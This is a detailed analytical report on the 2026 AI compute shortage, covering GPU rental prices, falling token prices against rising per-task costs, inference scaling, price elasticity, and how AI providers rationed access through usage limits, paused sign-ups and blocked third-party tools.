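Chip rents are better evidence of shortage than token counts, because they show what buyers will pay for one more chip. But prices move differently in different rental markets. Cloud companies usually fix the on-demand price, which customers pay to rent chips by the hour, and change it only when too many or too few chips are in use, so it stays flat for months and then jumps. Most rentals, by value, are under contracts of three months to five years. SemiAnalysis treats the one-year contract as the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because large developers turn to it when their own clusters fill up.

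| Chip and type of price | Earlier price per chip-hour | Later price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
| Blackwell, spot (Ornn) | $2.75, February 2026 | $4.08, April 2026 | +48% |
| B200, spot (Ornn) | $2.31, early March | $4.95, mid-April | +114% |
| B300, completed rentals (Ornn) | $14.30, mid-October | $10.87, late November | −24% |
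| H200, completed rentals (Ornn) | $7.77, 11 November | $6.53, late November | −16% |
| B200, completed rentals (Ornn) | $9.95, 8 November | $9.07, late November | −9% |

Ornn publishes an index of chip rents. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives the November prices, and the earlier prices in the last three rows are calculated from the percentage falls it reports. The B200 is a Blackwell chip, so the second and third rows probably describe much the same market. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz found a 114% increase, compared with 48% over a longer period, because he measured from early March, when the price was lower than in February. Both figures are fair descriptions of spring 2026.

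In early 2026, renters were renewing H100 contracts at the prices they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rents for the older H100 and H200 to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. Some renters sublet part of their clusters. SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked were sold out of H100s and H200s, even for orders of 64 chips.

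*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which tracks listings from 75 providers, found a median advertised price of $1.60 in November for a group that includes the H100, H200 and A100, up from $1.35 two years earlier. Ornn's H200 price that month was about four times as high, partly because the group includes weaker chips. SemiAnalysis also points out that buyers may not be able to get chips at the advertised price.

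### Sold out and oversupplied in the same autumn

On 23 October Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said AWS, its cloud business, was sold out for 2026 and "largely sold out" for 2027, with a good part of 2028 also sold. He was referring to "the big chunks", the large blocks that customers commit to in advance, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. AWS keeps some capacity back for on-demand users, but InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reported that practitioners still had trouble getting ordinary on-demand servers. About five weeks later The Information reported the surplus of unsold servers.

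Both reports can be right. Jassy was describing contracts that customers had already signed, while the November price falls affected capacity that was still for sale. Customers who have reserved chips for 2027 may also find they don't need them, as seems to have happened to the start-ups that were trying to offload rented servers in December. A sold-out provider has nothing available for new buyers, but the chips its customers have reserved may still go unused.

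In the week of 23 November, SemiAnalysis told institutional clients that SpaceX had cut its rents for small Blackwell clusters by 20–35%, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), and Musk confirmed the cut. The new price of $10 to $12 an hour is about what Anthropic and Google already paid for large clusters, so the cut removed the premium that small customers had paid because chips were hard to find. Musk said prices for large training clusters were still rising, which is consistent with this, though he was also trying to rent those clusters out.

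Rents for the older H100 chip were nearly 60% higher in late November than a year before, even though Nvidia's shares had lost almost half their value since October, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). Some analysts thought the rise might reflect tighter credit. Companies that can't borrow to buy new chips may keep renting old ones, which would push up rents while new chips went unsold.

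The fall of 30–40% in multi-year rents is harder to reconcile with Jassy's account, because those contracts cover the same years that AWS had largely sold. Eugene Cheah, who runs the start-up Featherless AI, reported a smaller drop, having rented B200 and B300 chips for three to five years at 20% below the average October rent, according to 财联社. Buyers may have expected more supply in 2027, given the shipments JPMorgan forecast and the new US curbs on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, which send some chips back to the American market. If so, AWS's customers had signed when rents were near their peak.

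Reports that Anthropic "handed back" chips are weak evidence that it needed less compute overall, because the batch was small and the chips were older. SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, which was already offering them to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour per chip, 23% below the market price in late November. At that price, the cluster would bring in about $180 million a month, or 6% of the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX from December. The $3.1 billion figure comes from *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026), an account of the dispute by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

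The rest of the lease matters much more. Anthropic's executives told analysts in early November that the lease would not run past mid-2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting, and on a much larger scale. IT之家 reports that the agreement can end on 90 days' notice after early 2027. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find new tenants for capacity that now rents for about $37 billion a year, just as the chips shipped in 2027 reached the market. For now the market is still expensive, with a B200 renting for nearly twice its mid-April price even after November's fall.

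## Falling prices and rising use

Chip rental prices rose over most of 2026, yet many AI tasks became much cheaper. "The cost of AI" can mean any of four quantities, which were moving in different directions late in the year.

| Quantity | What it measures | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | What a provider charges for a unit of text | Down 20% for OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models in November 2026 |
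| Price of a fixed score | The least a buyer must pay to reach a given test result | Down about 13-fold a year |
| Cost of a task on the best model | The bill for one job at the highest score available | Up from about $10 to $27 in autumn 2026 |
| Total spending | What a company pays for all its computing | Up about 4-fold a year at Anthropic |

### The price of a token

Providers quote prices per million tokens. Output usually costs five times as much as input. Cached input, which is text the chips have already processed and still have stored, costs far less than new input. The OpenAI prices below come from three reports by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models: *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Anthropic prices come from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and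 Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (early September) | $4 | $20 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (September) | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | $8 | $40 | $0.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |

Token prices have fallen over several years. Epoch AI notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2, and that GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 did at launch. Prices for the top models of 2026 have not fallen steadily. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship, and cut Astra's price by 20% two months later.

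Cached input prices fell most steeply. Anthropic cut them by 75% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026), so Fable 5 must have charged $1.00, and Fable 5.2 charges a fifth of that.

### The price of a fixed score

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by an average of about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, starting in 2023 according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

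The average covers a wide range. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The decline was fastest just after a score was first reached, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until its rivals catch up. Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI range of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

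These prices are for questions with checkable answers. Ordinary work also needs retries, checking and often a person's approval, as one reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article, and those costs have probably fallen more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall in prices comes from investors subsidizing customers' use. Investors may be subsidizing use at some companies, but Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 was nearly seven times its serving costs.

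### Why the price of a fixed score falls

Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in AI prices. Roodman and Bye find that AI gets cheaper six times as fast as computing does. If they are comparing compound rates, as seems likely, the price of computing falls about 1.5-fold a year, which leaves a further fall of about 8.5-fold to explain. Newer chips do suit inference better than their arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold growth is higher than the 3.4-fold growth Epoch AI estimated in May, but less than half the 10-fold growth in tokens.

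Smaller models catch up with larger ones. About eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score on Artificial Analysis' main index at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's did, which suggests that Sol is the smaller model. If so, the same racks can produce more tokens with Sol than with Astra.

Caching matters most for agents. Running the index on Fable 5.2 took 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At the list price of $8 per million tokens, the input alone would cost about $226,000. If the chips could reuse 96% of the input, the share vLLM reported for coding sessions, the input would cost about $17,000, or 59 cents per million tokens. That includes the $10 per million that Anthropic charges to store new text.

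Developers can cut the cost of serving a model by using fewer bits for each parameter. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and would take up 1,000 at eight, so the chips would need twice as long to read it for each round of output. The chips can also do about twice as many four-bit operations per second as eight-bit ones. But a developer can halve the bits only a few times before the model's answers get worse.

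Lower margins can reduce prices without saving any computation. If Anthropic had sold its tokens in early 2026 at the cost of serving them, its prices would have fallen nearly sevenfold. That equals about nine months of a 13-fold annual trend, and a company can eliminate its margin only once. Margins therefore can't explain a trend that has lasted for years, though they could explain a good deal of the fall in any single year. This matters for estimates of capacity because a price cut that comes out of margin doesn't let the same chips serve more users.

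### The cost of a task on the best model

Prices have fallen little for buyers who always want the best model. Artificial Analysis measures a model's cost by running it on nine sets of tasks, multiplying the tokens it uses by their prices, and taking a weighted average per task. In late October 2026, the top scorer was Claude Opus 5.5, with 58 points at $10.04 per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 at $26.54.

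Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task in October. Anthropic then set every token price 20% lower for Fable 5.2, but the cost per task doubled. Fable 5.2 must therefore have used about 2.5 times as many tokens per task, weighting each kind of token by its price. The cost per task had risen in September too, when Fable 5.1 cost 20% more than Fable 5 despite its cheaper cached input. LeMagIT's *Fable 5.1* (2026) attributes that increase to the newer model's higher token use.

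These figures are for the "max" setting, where the model does the most work before it answers. At its lowest setting, Opus 5.5 scores 35 and costs $0.98 per task, so the max setting scores 23 points higher at ten times the cost. On a test of coding tasks, however, Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task at the max setting and scored lower than it did one setting down.

A model with more expensive tokens can also cost less per task. In the same coding test, Fable 5.2 at its "high" setting cost $6.72 per task. Opus 5.5's tokens cost half as much, but it needed its "max" setting to get almost the same score, at $12.82 per task. GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, which roughly offset its higher price per token.

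These figures are hard to combine into a long time series because the tasks change. After Artificial Analysis moved to a harder index, the cost per task for GPT-6.1 Sol rose from $0.72 in September to $1.27 in October, although token prices stayed the same.

### Users, tasks, tokens and compute

Total spending on compute has risen quickly despite falling prices. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, which was more than in the first half of that year. It estimates that spending has grown 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. These totals include research, which took most of Anthropic's compute in early 2026.

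For the part that serves users, an identity shows how need can grow while each token gets cheaper:

compute needed = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × compute per token

Suppose that better chips and software cut the compute per token tenfold in a year, and that over the same year people begin to use short agent runs where they used to chat:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
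| Users | 1 million | 2 million | × 2 |
| Tasks per user per day | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Tokens per task | 5,000 | 50,000 | × 10 |
| Compute per 1,000 tokens | 1 unit | 0.1 unit | ÷ 10 |
| Compute needed per day | 50 million units | 150 million units | × 3 |

Longer tasks cancel the tenfold saving in compute per token, and growth in users and tasks triples the total. If tokens per task had stayed at 5,000, the provider would have needed only 15 million units, less than a third of its starting amount. The identity is true by definition, so it can't be used on its own to predict total compute. Its four factors also affect each other, since a drop in compute per token makes longer tasks affordable.

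### Why tasks use more tokens

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens as output. Agents also increase token use because they resend the whole text so far at each step. If every step adds k tokens, a run of n steps processes about k × n² ÷ 2 tokens of input. At 2,000 tokens per step, doubling a run from 20 to 40 steps raises the input from about 420,000 tokens to about 1.6 million, nearly four times as much.

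One comparison fits this closely. On a test of long office tasks, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) found that Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task and Claude Opus 5 about 103. Grok used about 0.5 billion input tokens and Opus about 2 billion, which must be totals for the whole test because neither model can read that much in a hundred turns. Opus therefore took about twice as many turns and used about four times the input. The match may be partly luck, since the models also write different amounts at each turn. Caching makes most of this input cheap, though not free.

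### Ord's evidence that gains come from more inference

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that longer chains of thought are the main source of better results. If he is right, tokens per task will keep rising. Developers had begun to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching good answers. This training might help a model do better with the same number of tokens, and it might also teach the model to make good use of many more. Ord wanted to separate these two effects.

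Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. As the number of output tokens grows a hundredfold, Sonnet 3.7's scores rise in a straight line on a logarithmic token scale. The older model lies slightly below that line. Ord counts the gap between the models at the same number of tokens as the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement, further along the line, as the gain from extra inference.

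| Benchmark | Gain at the same number of tokens (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, gaining the extra 28 points required chains of thought up to 30 times as long, at 30 times the cost per question. Longer chains also mean the same chips can run fewer copies of the model at once.

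Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to training. They measured the training effect by switching off Sonnet 3.7's reasoning, but acknowledged that the model still wrote a chain of thought about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's method corrects for that difference, so his split is better for this pair of models.

The split credits inference alone for a gain that also depends on training. The older model had not learned to use a reasoning chain 30 times as long, and Ord himself says that training taught Sonnet 3.7 to do so. This hardly matters for serving capacity, because the provider has to generate the tokens either way.

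A more serious limit is that Ord studied one pair of models from one company and could not test whether later rounds of training follow the same pattern. Evidence from 2026 models is mixed. GPT-6.1 Sol scored four points higher than GPT-6 Sol with only 10–30% more output tokens. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting, while the best open-weight models scored 32 at their highest. Those gains came from training, or at least from something other than longer chains of thought. But Opus 5.5 reaches 58 only at ten times the cost, and Fable 5.2 took the lead by using even more tokens. Ord's percentages probably don't apply to 2026 models, but his broader point holds for the highest scores.

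Epoch AI disputed the assumptions behind Ord's concern about lasting costs, according to gu-log's blog summary of the exchange, *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). If the cost of a given result falls 5- to 10-fold a year, an answer that needs 30 times the tokens returns to the old price in a year and a half to two years. That is a good reply for buyers content with a fixed level of ability, but it doesn't help those who always want the best model, because developers have tended to spend the savings on longer reasoning chains.

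### How use responds to price

Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the price falls by a factor f and the elasticity is e, use rises by a factor of f to the power e. For a tenfold fall in price:

| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | ÷ 3.2 |
| 1 | × 10 | None |
| 1.3 | × 20 | × 2 |

If compute per token falls in proportion to price, total compute changes in proportion to total spending. So when the price elasticity of demand is above one, greater efficiency makes the chip shortage worse. Economists call this the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who pointed out in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient.

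There is little direct evidence on the price elasticity of demand for tokens. Dividing the logarithm of the growth in tokens (10-fold a year) by the logarithm of the fall in price at a fixed score (13-fold) gives about 0.9, but that isn't a real elasticity. It may be too high, because many people would have started using AI in 2026 even at constant prices as the models had improved. But buyers also kept moving to better models and didn't get the full 13-fold cut, so it may be too low. The true figure could easily be above or below one.

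Some Apple engineers reportedly have a spending limit of $300 a day. An engineer who always reaches such a limit will use twice as many tokens if the price halves, an elasticity of exactly one. Someone on a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra per token, so a cut in token prices has no direct effect on how much they use.

Epoch AI expects efficiency to raise demand for inference by making new uses worth paying for, and to lower it by letting small models take over work that used to need large ones. In a shortage, it thinks large models would become more expensive and be used for the most valuable work, such as coding, while everyday users would move to smaller models without losing much.

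A provider that has run out of chips gains nothing by cutting its prices, since it can't serve the customers it would attract. So by the time OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices in November, either they had room to serve more on their top models or serving had become cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation, reporting that the new models produce output up to 30% faster than the versions they replaced.

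## How providers ration access

A provider that runs short of chips can raise its prices until enough customers give up, or it can ration its capacity through rules such as quotas and queues. AI companies have mostly rationed. Who loses out depends on the rule. A weekly quota, for example, limits the heaviest users, while a pause in sign-ups shuts out people who aren't customers yet.

### Rationing before 2026

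OpenAI had to ration ChatGPT almost as soon as it released the chatbot in November 2022. At busy times, visitors saw a notice that ChatGPT was at capacity and had to come back later. In February 2023 OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus, a $20 monthly subscription that included access at those times. When it released GPT-4 in March, it put developers who wanted API access on a waiting list and limited how many messages Plus subscribers could send, soon to 25 every three hours. A waiting list protects existing users by making newcomers bear the whole shortage. A message cap is easy to understand but crude, because a one-line question counts as much as a fifty-page document that takes hundreds of times the computation.

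In November 2023, OpenAI stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers for about a month after its first developer conference led to a jump in use. In March 2025, it limited image generation in ChatGPT and delayed the feature for free users because demand for a new image model exceeded its chip capacity. Google limited free access to Gemini 3 after a similar surge in November 2025, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*.

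Claude's weekly limits took effect on 28 August 2025. Anthropic added them because a small number of subscribers were running Claude Code, its coding agent, around the clock, which a cap on short bursts does little to prevent.

### Five-hour and weekly limits

Most AI subscriptions now have rate limits, which cap each user's usage in a given period. Claude Code has two that run independently, according to *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026). The five-hour limit starts with a user's first message and restricts intense bursts of use. The weekly limit resets at a fixed time every seven days and restricts sustained use. Vonk saves heavy work for just after the weekly reset, so these limits can change when people work as well as how much.

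Until March 2026, neither the five-hour limit nor the weekly limit depended on how busy the chips were. From 13 to 28 March, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits except between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Before that offer ended, an Anthropic employee announced on X that sessions would use up their five-hour limits faster during those weekday hours. Weekly limits stayed the same, so subscribers who could move their work to the evening lost no usage.

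The peak hours cover the American morning and the European afternoon, when people on both continents are at work. They take up most of the afternoon for a developer in Berlin but hardly affect one in Tokyo, where they start at 9 p.m. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the employee's estimate that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. Most of the effect fell on subscribers to the cheap Pro plan. Only about 2% of those on the largest plan, Max 20x, would see a real difference.

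On 26 March Anthropic shipped a bug that made Claude Code repeatedly discard its own reasoning mid-session, which drained users' limits faster (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). The screenshots of five-hour limits used up in 20 minutes may reflect the bug as much as the policy change.

Anthropic then loosened the limits in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
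|---|---|
| 6 May | Five-hour limits for Claude Code doubled, and the peak-hour reduction ended for Pro and Max |
| 13 May | Weekly limits for Claude Code 50% higher, as a temporary offer |
| 14 September | Weekly limits 25% above the old standard, permanently |
| 30 October | Five-hour limit removed for verified subscribers to Ultra, the new name for Max 20x |

Doubling only the five-hour limit let subscribers use the same weekly allowance in half as many sessions, which helped people who work in bursts. The May offer raised the weekly allowance itself. Anthropic extended the offer four times, and on 18 August it said that it hoped to make the higher limit permanent and that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks.

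The September change to Claude Code's weekly limits confused people because it was a 25% increase over the old standard but a 17% cut from the limits then in effect, which a temporary promotion had set at 150% of that standard. *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026) reported the increase, while Anthropic itself pointed out the cut. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) argues that a promotion that lasts four months becomes the regular product.

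GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, sets similar session and weekly limits on its coding assistant, Copilot. Both count tokens and weight them by model, so a large model uses up the allowance faster. GitHub said the session limits exist mainly to prevent overload at peak times, while the weekly limits control long tasks running in parallel, which result in "prohibitively high costs".

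### Smaller models and less reasoning

A provider can also use less computation on each answer by routing requests to a smaller model. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that Anthropic had started defaulting to Claude Sonnet, which is cheaper to run and less capable than Opus. Copilot subscribers who reach their weekly limit but still have paid requests left can continue only if they let GitHub's software choose the model.

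Lowering a model's reasoning effort shortens its chain of thought. On 4 March Anthropic cut Claude Code's default effort from "high" to "medium", citing faster replies, and later called the decision the wrong trade-off. On 16 April it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. It withdrew the instruction four days later, after finding that the limit measurably hurt the quality of the model's code.

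A lower default reasoning effort hurts users who don't know about it. Subscribers who hit a quota see a message and can plan around it, but when the model reasons less, they see only worse code and may blame their prompts. Anthropic says it does not purposely degrade its models. Whatever the motive, shorter chains of thought free up chips, and customers cannot tell whether a change was meant to improve speed or save capacity. This is probably why the episode damaged customers' trust more than the openly announced limits did.

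### Paused sign-ups

On 20 April GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its Student, Pro and Pro+ plans. The free plan stayed open and existing customers could still upgrade, according to GitHub (2026). GitHub also tightened usage limits, removed Anthropic's Opus models from the Pro plan, and offered refunds to subscribers who cancelled before 20 May.

On 1 June, GitHub (2026) introduced a larger Max plan and credit-based billing with budgets that customers can set, but kept sign-ups closed. It started reopening them on 17 June, just over eight weeks after the pause began, according to GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026). Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, has also paused subscriptions.

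Pausing new paid sign-ups protects existing subscribers but turns away people who can take their money to a competitor. It makes sense only if new subscribers are likely to add a lot of load. GitHub's decision to leave its free plan open fits this reasoning, because a free user gets a small allowance and adds little load, while a new Pro subscriber might run several agents at once.

In April, Anthropic's pricing page showed some visitors a $20 Pro plan that no longer included Claude Code. The company's head of growth described this as a test on about 2% of new sign-ups and said usage had "changed fundamentally" since Anthropic designed the plans.

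### Blocked tools and usage credits

OpenClaw runs a model as a personal agent that can browse the web, manage a calendar and answer messages all day. Many people ran it on their Claude subscriptions. From noon Pacific time on 4 April, Anthropic stopped those subscriptions from covering outside tools, starting with OpenClaw, according to the customer email reproduced in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*. Subscribers could still use Claude in Anthropic's own products, or pay extra to keep using OpenClaw. Anthropic gave them a one-time credit to soften the change.

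According to The Next Web (2026), Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told customers that capacity was "a resource we manage thoughtfully" and that Anthropic was putting users of its own products first. A token takes the same chip time whichever program requests it, unless the program makes poor use of stored text, so capacity alone doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted other companies' software. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) lists control over how people use the models as a motive, alongside cost and capacity.

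Anthropic allowed outside tools again in mid-May, with a separate monthly credit to pay for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). A credit is an allowance measured in money or tokens. Customers pay a flat price until they use it up, so only heavy users have to pay for extra use or stop. OpenAI made a similar change in early April, when it switched business customers of Codex, its coding agent, from per-message to per-token pricing.

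Estimates of how much these users cost vary widely. The Next Web put a full day of OpenClaw on a $200-a-month plan at $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* reports that an analyst who lost subscription cover that weekend, and who admits to being a demanding user, was actually billed $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month.

These are API prices, and Anthropic's own costs are much lower. At about 15 cents of serving cost per dollar of revenue, the analyst cost Anthropic between $110 and $220 a month, so a $200 plan roughly covered it. A user at the low end of The Next Web's range would have cost about $4,400 a month. Anthropic probably lost money on a few subscribers who ran agents all day, and at worst lost a little on many others who used Claude heavily.

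### Large customers

Companies that pay by the token usually don't face daily or weekly quotas, but a provider can still limit how fast they send requests. Some avoid this by buying reserved capacity, paying for a fixed amount of throughput whether or not they use it. Everyone else shares what remains, so the shortage falls on small customers and those with irregular demand.

Anthropic has been moving towards a related kind of contract. Kahn reports that it offers businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year, non-cancellable deals with a minimum spend. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. These deals don't necessarily set aside any chips for the customer, but they help Anthropic decide how many to order.

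Even very large customers can face limits. On 28 June the Financial Times reported that Google had capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because it couldn't supply as much computing capacity as Meta wanted. Meta had used Gemini to remove harmful content and scams. It told its staff to use tokens more efficiently and moved work to its own model, Muse Spark, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). Several other Google clients also faced restrictions. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Google and Meta declined to comment. Meta competes with Google in AI and advertising, so its access may not have been Google's highest priority.

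### Cancelled products and outages

OpenAI took the most drastic step when it ended Sora, its video generator. It announced the decision on 24 March, closed the app on 26 April and planned to end the API on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that Sora was using a lot of compute, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted some of it for coding and business products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* describes the decision as a move to more profitable investments.

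OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was making hard choices about which projects to shelve because it did not have enough compute. She also said she spent much of her time looking for capacity that OpenAI could use soon.

If the limits are too loose, the service fails for everyone using it. Claude's API was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported in The Decoder. That is almost 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% that established cloud companies usually achieve. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* put the availability of Anthropic's core services at about 99.1%, which amounts to nearly 80 hours of downtime a year.

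Neither figure separates overload from software faults, so the shortage caused an unknown share of the outages. But outages affect the customers a provider most wants to keep. David Hsu, who founded the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but moved to OpenAI because Claude kept going down. Losing such customers gives a provider a good reason to limit its $20 subscribers sooner.

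### Why flat-rate plans fail

Agents have made heavy users of flat-rate subscriptions more common and more expensive to serve. Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month. Ninety of them cost the provider $5 each, and the other ten run agents and cost $200 each. The provider collects $2,000 a month and spends $2,450.

| Policy | Revenue | Cost of serving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20, no limit | $2,000 | $2,450 | −$450 |
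| $30, no limit, 40 light users leave | $1,800 | $2,250 | −$450 |
| $20, heavy users limited to $50 of cost | $2,000 | $950 | +$1,050 |

Ten of the 100 customers account for 82% of both cost and chip use. Raising the price by 50% doesn't help the provider, because the customers who leave are the ones who were cheap to serve, while the heavy users' agents keep running. A usage limit cuts the chips needed by 61%, and the other 90 customers never notice it. If all ten heavy users leave because of the limit, the provider's profit rises from $1,050 to $1,350. Losing them may still hurt the provider, because programmers who love a tool persuade their employers to buy it.

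The example also shows why firms limit use before they raise prices. A limit affects only the few subscribers who cause the problem, whereas a price rise affects everyone. The Decoder points out that raising prices would also be risky while the leading companies are competing for users. Heim thinks companies prefer rate limits "so everybody gets the experience", but expects higher prices to resolve the shortage eventually.

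Limits are also easier to change than prices. Anthropic altered or extended Claude Code's allowances about eight times between May and October, while the two largest plans still cost $100 and $200 a month. But a smaller allowance at the same price costs more per unit for anyone who uses all of it. A cut from 150 to 125 units raised the price of each unit by 20%.

America Online, then the largest internet provider in the United States, had a similar problem in December 1996, when it replaced hourly charges with a flat $19.95 a month. An extra hour online now cost customers nothing, so they stayed connected, the modems filled up, and people who dialled in heard busy signals for weeks. State attorneys general pressed the company into offering refunds, and it spent heavily on new modems. The flat rate survived, partly because one customer could occupy one telephone line for at most 24 hours a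 day. AI subscribers have no such limit because they can leave ten agents running overnight, and chips take longer to add than modems did.

### Chips or margins

In *Starving Genies*, Kent Beck, the software engineer who created the Extreme Programming method, doubts that a lack of chips explains the limits. He argues that Google and Amazon make their own chips and Anthropic has a preferential supply agreement, yet all three cut limits at the same time. He also rules out delays in building data centres, which would affect companies at different times, and a lack of money to serve everyone, since the companies can raise almost unlimited capital. He concludes that usage limits are a signal to investors, who want evidence that AI companies will one day make a profit.

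The argument relies heavily on the timing. But companies would also run short at the same time if coding agents raised demand for all of them at once, and if they all depended on TSMC and the same three memory makers. The companies also did not all tighten their limits together. When Anthropic cut its peak-hour limits, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios. Spot rental prices for Nvidia's B200 more than doubled between early March and mid-April, which is hard to explain if nobody was short of chips.

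A more modest version of the margin reading is that providers limit heavy subscribers because they lose money on them. This is much harder to dismiss, because in a shortage both motives lead to the same decision. A chip that runs a subscriber's agent can't serve an API customer who would pay several times the cost, so a provider that saves chips also protects its margin. The two readings make different predictions only in certain situations:

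| Situation | If chips are the limit | If margins are the reason | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips arrive | Limits loosen | Limits stay | Anthropic loosened them with the SpaceX deal |
| Quiet hours | Limits loosen | Limits stay | Claude's five-hour limits loosened, and its weekly limits applied all day |
| Customers pay by the token | They face limits too | They don't | Google capped Meta |
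| A flat plan becomes metered | Limits stay until chips arrive | Limits ease at once | GitHub reopened sign-ups 16 days after its new billing began |

Anthropic's May notice is the best evidence for a shortage of chips. In it, the company said it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. On the same day it doubled the five-hour limits, ended the peak-hour reduction and raised the API limits for Opus. The API limits had restricted customers who pay by the token, and a company worried only about margins would have wanted to serve them. However, Anthropic raised the limits while it was still expecting the chips to arrive "within the month". OpenAI was courting Anthropic's unhappy customers at the time, so competition may have hastened the increases.

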